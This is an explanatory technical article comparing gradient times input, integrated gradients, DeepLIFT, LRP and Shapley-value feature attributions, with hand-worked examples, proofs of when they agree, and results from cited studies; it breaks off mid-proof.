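# Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Shapley values: when they agree and why they differ

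## The four methods and a small network on which they disagree

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's blood pressure) a positive or negative number for how much it contributed to that output. An eye doctor might use these numbers to see which part of a retinal scan led a model to predict disease, and an engineer might use them to find out that the prediction depended on a label in the corner of the image instead.

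Gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and Shapley values are four widely used ways to produce the list. On a large model, the computation they need ranges from one pass through the network to more passes than any computer could finish, so people often use a faster method even when they would prefer a slower one's answer. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses DeepLIFT because it gives an estimate from a single point, while IG would need many gradients. Whether this substitution does any harm depends on the model.

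Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got both outcomes in one study. They worked with features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as many separate, mostly inactive features) had found inside the language model GPT-2 Small. On these features they trained two small classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Then they ran IG, a version of gradient times input, and SHAP, a package that computes or estimates Shapley values. For a linear classifier the three methods gave identical numbers. For a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, the rank correlations between them fell to between 0.42 and 0.80. (In that case SHAP used an estimator that itself builds on DeepLIFT.)

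They also warn against reading too much into agreement between methods. When they switched features off or turned them up inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its output, the attributions tracked the measured effects poorly, even where the methods tracked each other well. So even if one method's numbers match another's closely enough to replace them, they may not be a good guide to cause and effect.

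### Neurons, gradients and baselines

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns a negative total into 0 and leaves a positive total unchanged. The total before the ReLU is called the neuron's pre-activation. Training sets the weights and biases, and attribution methods don't change them.

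The network is a function f from an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) to an output. For a classifier, f is usually the raw score of one class before the network converts scores to probabilities. This choice affects the attributions. The DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), considers a model that adds two features and applies a sigmoid function to the sum, which maps it to the range 0 to 1. If both features start at 0, the output starts at 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is practically 1, and the first feature gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is also practically 1, but each feature gets 0.25. The first feature's attribution halves although its value doubles, which would not happen with attributions for the sum itself.

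The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is the list of all these rates at one input. Software computes it by backpropagation, a single pass from the output back to the inputs that multiplies slopes along the way. The slope of a ReLU is 1 where its pre-activation is positive and 0 where it is negative.

The baseline x' is the reference input against which a feature's contribution is measured. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced IG, reason that people who blame a cause implicitly imagine its absence, and they use the baseline to model that absence. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images and all-zero embeddings for text, where embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words. Shrikumar and colleagues, who call the baseline a reference,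 advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the expected frequency of each letter in the background.

The choice of baseline can also reflect what an explanation is for. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of an applicant whom a model has refused a loan. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets no credit because it is the same in the baseline and the input, so the explanation focuses on things the applicant could change.

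A method can give different attributions for different baselines, and both can be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to use the same baseline for both.

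Choosing a baseline x' fixes the total to be attributed, which is the change in the output, f(x) − f(x'). An attribution method satisfies completeness if its attributions always sum to this total.

### What each method computes, and at what cost

Gradient times input carries over a habit from linear models, where analysts look at each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. A network has no single coefficient for a feature, so the partial derivative at x takes its place:

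xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

Captum, a common attribution library, uses the same definition (*AGOP-IxG*, 2026). Computing the attributions takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The formula has no explicit baseline, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly measures from an input of all zeros. Some researchers, including Xie and Al-Moubayed, multiply the gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ instead of xᵢ, which is equivalent when the baseline x' is zero. Neither version guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in the output.

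IG uses gradients from the whole straight line between baseline and input. A point on that line is x' + α(x − x'), with α running from 0 to 1, and the attribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

The attribution is the feature's change multiplied by its average partial derivative along the line. Economists use the same formula to share costs and call it the Aumann-Shapley value. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change as α grows is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x'), and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal and completeness holds. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but the line normally crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect the integral.

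Software replaces the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points, averages the results, and multiplies by the feature's change, so it needs about m gradients. The amount of computation does not grow exponentially with the number of features, according to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which considers IG for bank forecasts but warns that the banks' software may not supply the derivatives IG needs. The number of points, or steps, required varies a good deal. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 per cent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. For an image network, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a completeness error below 1 per cent of the output change with eight steps,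 the fewest tried, and treats 64 as ample. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, needed far more for a classifier built on a language model with 3 billion parameters. To explain one answer, they averaged IG over 128 baselines, using 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients.

Because of completeness, users can check whether m is large enough by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x'). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for functions with continuous derivatives, the difference between the two is exactly the numerical integration error summed over all features. The check matters even when the ranking of features looks stable. In four test cases, Achara and colleagues used a version of IG that samples its baselines and points at random.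 Increasing the number of samples hardly changed the ranking of words (the median rank correlation was 0.995), yet the attributions missed the required sum by a median of 0.065, on an output that runs from 0 to 1 and against a tolerance of 0.01. They add that the sum can be correct even when individual attributions are wrong, because errors on separate features can cancel.

DeepLIFT avoids the many gradients by comparing just two states of the network. It runs the network on x' and on x and records how much every neuron changed between the two runs, writing Δ for the change. It then makes one backward pass, much like backpropagation, with multipliers in place of derivatives. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets

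multiplier = Δoutput / Δinput

and falls back on the ordinary derivative when Δinput is close to zero. The backward pass multiplies these numbers along each route from a feature to the output and adds up the routes. Multiplying the result by xᵢ − x'ᵢ gives the feature's attribution. At every neuron the contributions add up to that neuron's change, so completeness holds by construction. (DeepLIFT has another rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. The closely related epsilon-LRP passes back the output's value instead of its change.)

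The method takes one forward pass for the prediction, one backward pass, and one forward pass on the baseline. A user with many inputs and one baseline needs to run the baseline pass only once. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on medical data, rates this as needing far less computation than IG.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their input values one at a time, in some order. Each switch changes the output by some amount, which is the feature's marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders. Write N for the set of all d features, S for a set of features already switched,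 and v(S) for the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorial weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Completeness holds because the changes in any single order add up to f(x) − f(x'), so the changes averaged over all orders do too. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley and show that versions replacing an absent feature with an average over data can give very different results.

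The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set S, which takes 2^d evaluations. Twenty features require about a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at that number of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the number of evaluations, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that even one order for such an image takes 10,000 calls to the network, more than IG needs in total.

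### One network, worked by hand

A network with two features and two neurons is enough to pull all four methods apart:

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1)

y = ReLU(h + x₂ − 1)

Every weight is 1 and both biases are −1. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 2). At the baseline, the first pre-activation is 0 − 1 = −1, so h = 0. The second is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so y = 0. At the input, the first pre-activation is 2 − 1 = 1, so h = 1, and the second is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so y = 2. The change in output to divide is therefore 2.

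Gradient times input uses only the slopes at (2, 2). Both pre-activations are positive there, so both ReLUs have slope 1. The partial derivative is 1 for x₂ and 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁, which passes through both neurons. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives attributions of (2, 2), which sum to 4, twice the output.

IG averages the partial derivatives along the line (2α, 2α) as α goes from 0 to 1. For α < 1/2, the first pre-activation, 2α − 1, is negative, so h = 0. The second pre-activation is then also 2α − 1, so both partial derivatives are 0. For α > 1/2, h = 2α − 1 and the second pre-activation is (2α − 1) + 2α − 1 = 4α − 2, which is positive, so both partial derivatives are 1. Each derivative therefore averages 1/2. Multiplying by the input change of 2 gives attributions of (1, 1), which sum to 2.

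(The same line shows the completeness check at work. With m = 5, the points are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and three of the five lie past the midpoint. The average derivative comes out as 3/5, the attributions as 1.2 each, and the total as 2.4 instead of 2. With 51 points the total is about 2.04.)

The Rescale rule gives each neuron a multiplier equal to the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its pre-activation. At the first neuron, the pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and h goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. At the second neuron, the pre-activation goes from −1 to 2 and y goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Feature x₁ passes through both neurons and gets 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Feature x₂ passes only through the second and gets 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The two attributions add up to 2.

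For the Shapley value, four outputs suffice, one for each way of mixing baseline and input values:

- f(0, 0) = 0.
- f(2, 0) = 0, because h = 1 and the second pre-activation is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- f(0, 2) = 1, because h = 0 and the second pre-activation is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.
- f(2, 2) = 2.

If x₁ goes first, it adds 0 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ goes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 for x₁ and (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2 for x₂. The total is again 2.

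| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Work for this network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 | one gradient |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | one gradient per step |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | two forward passes, one backward pass |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 | four evaluations of f |

These values are exact, so more steps or samples would not make the methods agree. IG attributes half of the output's change to x₁, the Rescale rule a third, and the Shapley value a quarter. Gradient times input fails the completeness check because its total is wrong, but the other three methods pass. A user who wanted Shapley values but ran DeepLIFT therefore couldn't detect the difference from the total. The following sections explain each gap in the table, starting with the one between gradient times input and IG.

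## When gradient times input gives the same answer as integrated gradients

On the two-neuron network, gradient times input gave (2, 2) and IG gave (1, 1). With a zero baseline, the formulas differ only in that gradient times input uses the partial derivative at x, while IG uses its average along the line from the baseline to x. They agree on a non-zero feature exactly when the derivative at x equals that average. The simplest case is a derivative that is constant along the line.

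### Linear models

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every point. It is a constant, so it leaves the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

In a linear model, gradient times input is wᵢxᵢ and integrated gradients is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), where x'ᵢ is the feature's baseline value. They differ by wᵢx'ᵢ, so for a feature with a non-zero weight they agree only if its baseline value is zero. Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ instead of xᵢ removes the difference.

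The other methods give the same number as IG, wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). For a linear step, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the difference xᵢ − x'ᵢ by the weight wᵢ. The Shapley value averages the change in output from switching feature i over all orders, and that change is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) whichever features have already switched. Occlusion, a simpler method, resets one feature to its baseline value and measures the drop in output, which is the same amount.

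Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show why so many methods agree on linear models. They consider any method that satisfies completeness, gives zero to a feature that never affects the output, and gives a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of their attributions. A linear model is a sum of models wᵢxᵢ that each use one feature. In each of these, the other features get zero, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change in output, wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ).

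Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the linear case with two investments. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would earn more in the second. But the first contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 to the final capital of $115,000, and the second only 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints the second contribution as 1,000, which is a slip, since the two would then not add up to the total.)

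These contributions assume a baseline of zero. Suppose the investor instead compares with an earlier plan to put $95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second. IG now gives 1.05 × 5,000 = $5,250 and $10,000, so the second investment contributes more. Gradient times input still gives $105,000 and $10,000, because its formula doesn't include a baseline.

### Sensitivity-n and additive models

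Ancona and colleagues also argue that the methods fully agree only on linear models. Their argument uses a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the fall in the output when those features are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a zero baseline.

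According to their Proposition 4, gradient times input, IG, the Rescale rule, epsilon-LRP and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. The "if" half is correct for a zero baseline because each feature contributes wᵢxᵢ regardless of the others, so the contributions of any set of features add up to the effect of removing that set.

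The proof of the "only if" half assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. If each feature's attribution matches the effect of removing it alone, the two attributions can't add up to the joint effect. The two-neuron network does have such a pair. At (2, 2) its output is 2. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 2 rather than by their sum, 3.

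However, some nonlinear models have no such pair. Take f = x₁² + x₂² at (3, 1). Removing x₁ lowers the output by 9, removing x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 10. The partial derivative for x₁ is 2x₁, which averages 3 on the way from 0 to 3, so IG gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 3 = 9. The same calculation gives x₂ an attribution of 1. These attributions match the output changes for each feature alone and for both together, so IG satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient times input gives 3 × 6 = 18 and 1 × 2 = 2, so it does not satisfy Sensitivity-n. IG also satisfies Sensitivity-n for any other additive model, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each, because it gives each feature the change in its own function.

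One could rescue the proposition by reading it as a claim about all five methods together, since gradient times input fails on the squares. But f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) defeats that reading too. Away from the kinks, all five methods give feature i an attribution of ReLU(xᵢ), and these satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Yet the model is not linear if its inputs can be positive or negative. The proof does establish that no method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n when features interact, as they do in most networks. (Ancona and colleagues also measured how close each method comes on trained networks, which matters most for comparing the Rescale rule with IG.)

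### Models that scale with their input

The sum of two ReLUs is one of a much larger class of nonlinear models on which gradient times input equals IG. A function is positively homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the whole input by any positive number a multiplies the output by aᵏ. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that for such a function, with k at least 1, IG from a zero baseline is gradient times input divided by k, so the two are equal when k is 1.

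The proof starts from f(αx) = αᵏ f(x) and differentiates both sides with respect to xᵢ. The chain rule puts a factor α on the left:

α × ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

Dividing by α gives the derivative at any point αx on the line from zero to x. It is the derivative at x multiplied by αᵏ⁻¹. Putting this into the formula for IG gives

IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) × ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

The sum of squares has degree 2, so gradient times input gave 18 and 2 where IG gave 9 and 1. The product x₁x₂ also has degree 2, and at (1, 1) gradient times input gives each feature 1 while IG gives each 1/2. Dividing every attribution by the same k doesn't change their ranking, so a user who needs only the ranking can use either method on such a model.

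The two methods agree exactly when k = 1, and ReLU networks without biases have degree 1. Multiplying the input by a positive number a multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by a. Since ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z), the factor passes through the nonlinearity and then through each later layer to the output. This scaling never switches a neuron on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to x, although it can differ for inputs in other directions.

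For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has slopes 1 and −1 at (3, 1). Gradient times input and IG both give (3, −1), which sums to the output of 2. At (1, 3) both give (0, 0), and the output is 0. This function is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when f is linear.

The result does not extend to Shapley values. At (3, 1), adding x₁ first raises the output by 3, and adding x₂ then lowers it by 1. If x₂ is added first, the output does not change, and adding x₁ then raises it by 2. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of (2.5, −0.5).

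### Training networks without biases

Hesse and colleagues used the result to compute exact IG attributions from a single gradient, by removing the bias from every layer of a network before training it. This works if the remaining operations also have degree 1, as do convolutions, skip connections, average pooling, max pooling and variants of the ReLU such as Leaky ReLU.

They trained three image classifiers, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their version of ResNet-50 has no normalisation layers, which would have needed separate treatment. Accuracy here is the share of test images whose correct category is among the model's top five predictions. The gap is the difference between gradient times input and IG at each pixel, as a percentage of the IG value, averaged over pixels and images.

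| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The small gaps in the networks without biases come from numerical integration in IG. The large gaps in the networks with biases may overstate the disagreement on important pixels, because a percentage difference becomes very large wherever the IG value is close to zero.

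The saved computation matters most to people who compute attributions at every training step, for instance to penalise a model for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues tried this on American health survey data, with a small network that predicted whether a person would be alive ten years later. Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that samples its baselines, needed about 32 samples per step to match their single gradient, and did slightly better with more samples. In their measurements on ResNet-50, training with 32 samples was about 130 times slower.

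They also list drawbacks. A network without biases always outputs zero for a zero input, which may not suit the task. The result holds only for a zero baseline, which tends to give low attributions to features with values near zero. They advise users to test whether their model can do without biases. This is sensible, since their evidence comes from three image classifiers and one small network.

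*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes networks whose output is the input multiplied by a matrix that depends on the input. In some versions with biases, the bias terms made up most of the difference in score between the top two classes, so an explanation that left them out would have missed most of that difference. The researchers fixed the biases at zero, but some models then learned to compute a substitute from the edges of the image.

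*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to language models. Their gates, normalisation and attention stop the output from scaling in proportion to the input, so the method holds the nonlinear terms in these parts fixed at their values for one input. Multiplying the resulting matrix of derivatives by the input reproduces the model's output embedding almost exactly. But holding those terms fixed changes the derivatives, so the product is not ordinary gradient times input, and the near-exact reconstruction doesn't show that it equals IG.

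### Where the biases go

For a ReLU network that keeps its biases, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, work out exactly what gradient times input leaves out. They treat each bias as an extra input. Multiplying the features and the biases together by a positive a multiplies the output by a, so the result for degree 1 applies to the enlarged list of inputs:

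f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

In the two-neuron network, both biases are −1, and at (2, 2) the output has slope 1 with respect to each, so the bias terms add up to −2. Gradient times input adds up to 4, and adding the bias terms gives the output, 2. The full-gradient representation lists the bias terms separately. IG gives attributions only to the features, 1 each, so it in effect adds half of the −2 to each feature's gradient times input.

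If B is the sum of the bias terms at x, gradient times input adds up to f(x) − B. IG from a zero baseline adds up to f(x) − f(0), so the two totals differ by f(0) − B. A bias added directly to the output contributes equally to f(0) and B, so it doesn't affect this difference. The difference comes from biases inside the network, which change where neurons switch on.

Shrikumar and colleagues give the simplest case, a single neuron ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, gradient times input and IG are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output and the IG attribution are only 0.1, but gradient times input attributes 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. The researchers also saw this effect in a network they trained to detect two short patterns in simulated DNA. As the match to a pattern became stronger, gradient times input jumped and then changed little, so weak matches could receive attributions that were too high. IG and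 DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

Deleting the bias parameters does not remove every such effect. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, subtracts a stored average from each neuron's input, which also acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth nonlinearities such as the sigmoid also contribute, because a tangent to the curve usually doesn't pass through the origin.

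A user can check for disagreement by comparing the sum of gradient times input with f(x) − f(0), which takes one extra forward pass. If the two differ, gradient times input can't equal IG, but the individual attributions may still differ from IG's even when the totals match. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), gradient times input gives (2, −2) and IG gives (1, −1), and both sum to the correct total of 0. Computing the gradient again at x/2 detects this disagreement, because the gradient is (1, −1) there and (2, −2) at x, whereas a function that is homogeneous of degree 1 would have the same gradient at both points.

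### Saturation

Gradient times input can also assign zero to a feature that caused the entire change in the output. The standard example, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is 0. IG multiplies the change in x, which is 2, by the average slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1.

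Saturation, where the output levels off as the input grows, also depends on biases. Without them, scaling up the input to a ReLU network scales its output by the same factor, so the output can't level off at a nonzero value.

Saturation can also make occlusion misleading. The two-feature function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 1 at (1, 1) and stays at 1 if either feature alone drops to zero, so occlusion gives (0, 0). Gradient times input also gives (0, 0), because the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. IG, the Rescale rule and the Shapley value all give each feature 1/2.

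Srinivas and Fleuret disagree that a zero attribution is a mistake. In the one-feature example, their full-gradient method gives the whole output of 1 to the outer bias, the constant 1 at the front of the formula. They prefer this because it needs no baseline, while the IG attribution depends on the baseline the user picks. The two methods suit different questions. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, and the constant accounts for the output's value. But a user who asks why the output is 1 here and 0 at the baseline needs an answer that involves x, because only x changed.

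### Small changes from the baseline

Saturation and switching neurons cause trouble because the slope changes between the baseline and the input. If the input is close enough to the baseline, the slope has little room to change. To compare the methods there, multiply the gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and write δᵢ for this difference. If the gradient is continuous around the baseline, all four methods give

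δᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x') + an error that shrinks faster than the size of the change

As x approaches x', the derivative at x used by gradient times input approaches the derivative at x', and so does the average derivative along the line used by IG. For the Shapley value, each marginal contribution is δᵢ times the partial derivative at some point between two nearby inputs, and that derivative approaches the same limit. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues note that the Rescale multiplier approaches the ordinary derivative as a neuron's input approaches its baseline value. The DeepLIFT limit requires that no neuron is at a kink when the network runs on the baseline.

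In a ReLU network, the four methods can agree exactly over a small region. If the input to the two-neuron network moves from a baseline of (2, 2) to (2.1, 2.2), both neurons stay on throughout, and every method gives (0.1, 0.2). For a smooth function, the agreement is only approximate. With f = x₁x₂, a baseline of (1, 1) and an input of (1.1, 1.2), the gradient at the input multiplied by the change gives (0.12, 0.22), while IG and the Shapley value both give (0.11, 0.21). Halving both changes cuts the difference on each feature from 0.01 to 0.0025.

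When the baseline is at a kink, moving the input closer to it doesn't reduce the relative disagreement between methods. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3ε, ε), gradient times input and IG both give (3ε, −ε), while the Shapley values are (2.5ε, −0.5ε), for any ε > 0.

The error depends on how curved the function is. Let M be the largest curvature on the line between baseline and input (the largest operator norm of the matrix of second derivatives). The gradient at any point on the line differs from the gradient at x by at most M times the distance between the two points. Averaging over the line then shows that, for feature i, the gradient multiplied by the change is within M × |δᵢ| × ‖δ‖ / 2 of IG, where ‖δ‖ is the distance from baseline to input. In the product example, M is 1 and the bound for x₁ is about 0.011, just above the actual error of 0.01.

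Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method with the three properties they assume gives attributions equal to the gradient times the change in the input, plus the method's attributions for the part of f that a straight-line approximation leaves out. For inputs between 0 and 1, they bound this extra part by L × d × M / 2, where L limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly, d is the number of features, and M is now the largest curvature anywhere in that range. They conclude that all such methods behave like gradient times input on nearly linear models.

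But IG has no finite L. The function ε × sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε) never exceeds ε in size, yet its partial derivatives are always 1 and −1 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). IG therefore gives (1, −1) however small ε is. The Shapley value has a finite L because it uses only the model's outputs, but the factor d makes the bound weak for images. With 10,000 pixels, the bound is 5,000 × L × M.

### A test on handwritten digits

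These conditions don't show how often the two methods differ enough to matter on a real network. Shrikumar and colleagues provide some evidence from MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images. They trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2 per cent of the test images correctly. They then used each attribution method to choose pixels whose removal would turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3.

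For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20 per cent of the image). They scored each method by how far this shifted the network's log-odds from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000 images of the original digit. IG and gradient times input performed about equally well. IG did no better with 10 intervals than with 5, so the similar results probably aren't due to using too few steps. The researchers concluded that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on MNIST.

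However, the test can miss some differences between the two methods. It uses the attributions only to choose pixels, so it can't detect an error that multiplies them all by the same factor. The background of an MNIST image is also zero, as was the baseline, so both methods give every background pixel an attribution of zero and can differ only on the strokes of the digit. Hesse and colleagues compared the attributions themselves on the ImageNet networks with biases and found an average gap of at least 79 per cent.

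## Computing LRP and DeepLIFT by changing the slope of each nonlinearity

Gradient times input and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule each make one backward pass, but on the two-neuron network gradient times input gave (2, 2) and the Rescale rule gave (2/3, 4/3). The difference comes from one number at each neuron, the slope used for its nonlinearity. *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), an early version of their paper on Sensitivity-n, showed that the Rescale rule and epsilon-LRP are both ordinary backpropagation with that slope replaced by another number. This makes both methods easy to program and shows when they agree with each other and with gradient times input.

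### A derivative as a sum over paths

A path leads from a feature through a series of neurons to the output. It crosses connections, each with a weight, and nonlinearities, each with a slope. The chain rule multiplies the weights and slopes along each path and adds up the products:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of weights) × (product of slopes)

A network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons has 10²⁰ paths from each feature to the output. Backpropagation adds up their contributions one layer at a time, so it doesn't have to list them.

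Write a(z) for a neuron's output when its pre-activation is z, so that its slope is a'(z). Ancona and colleagues keep the weights and replace every slope with a number g(z) that depends on the method:

modified ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of weights) × (product of g(z))

In the two-neuron network, every weight is 1. The only path from x₁ to the output goes through both neurons, and the only path from x₂ goes through just the second. At (2, 2), the attribution is therefore 2 × g₁ × g₂ for x₁ and 2 × g₂ for x₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the slopes used at the first and second neurons. The neurons' pre-activations are 1 and 2 at this input, and both are −1 at the baseline.

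| Method | g(z) | g₁ | g₂ | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | a'(z) | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| Epsilon-LRP | a(z)/z | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (a(z) − a(z'))/(z − z') | 1/2 | 2/3 | (2/3, 4/3) |

Here z' is the neuron's pre-activation at the baseline. On a graph of the nonlinearity, a'(z) is the slope of the tangent at z. The LRP ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at z, and the Rescale multiplier is the slope of the line joining the points on the curve at z' and z. The first two methods multiply the modified gradient by xᵢ, and the Rescale rule multiplies it by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

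IG averages true gradients, so it doesn't replace the slope of any nonlinearity with a g(z). The Rescale rule averages each neuron's slope separately and then multiplies the averages, so in general it only approximates IG.

The path formula covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, but not networks that multiply two activations together, as gates and attention do.

### The proof for epsilon-LRP

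Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP without derivatives. The method starts with the output value, which they call the output's relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations aᵢwᵢⱼ. In epsilon-LRP, neuron i in the layer below receives

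rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))] × rⱼ

The pre-activation zⱼ is the sum of all the aᵢwᵢⱼ plus the bias bⱼ. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. The relevance that reaches a feature is its attribution. (Ancona and colleagues print the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it several times, but their proof counts it once.)

Their Proposition 1 states that this rule gives rᵢ = aᵢDᵢ at every neuron, provided ε is small enough to ignore. Here Dᵢ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ, using g(z) = a(z)/z.

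The proof is by induction from the output backwards. At the output, the relevance is the output value and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds in one layer, so that rⱼ = a(zⱼ)Dⱼ. In the layer below, the LRP rule gives

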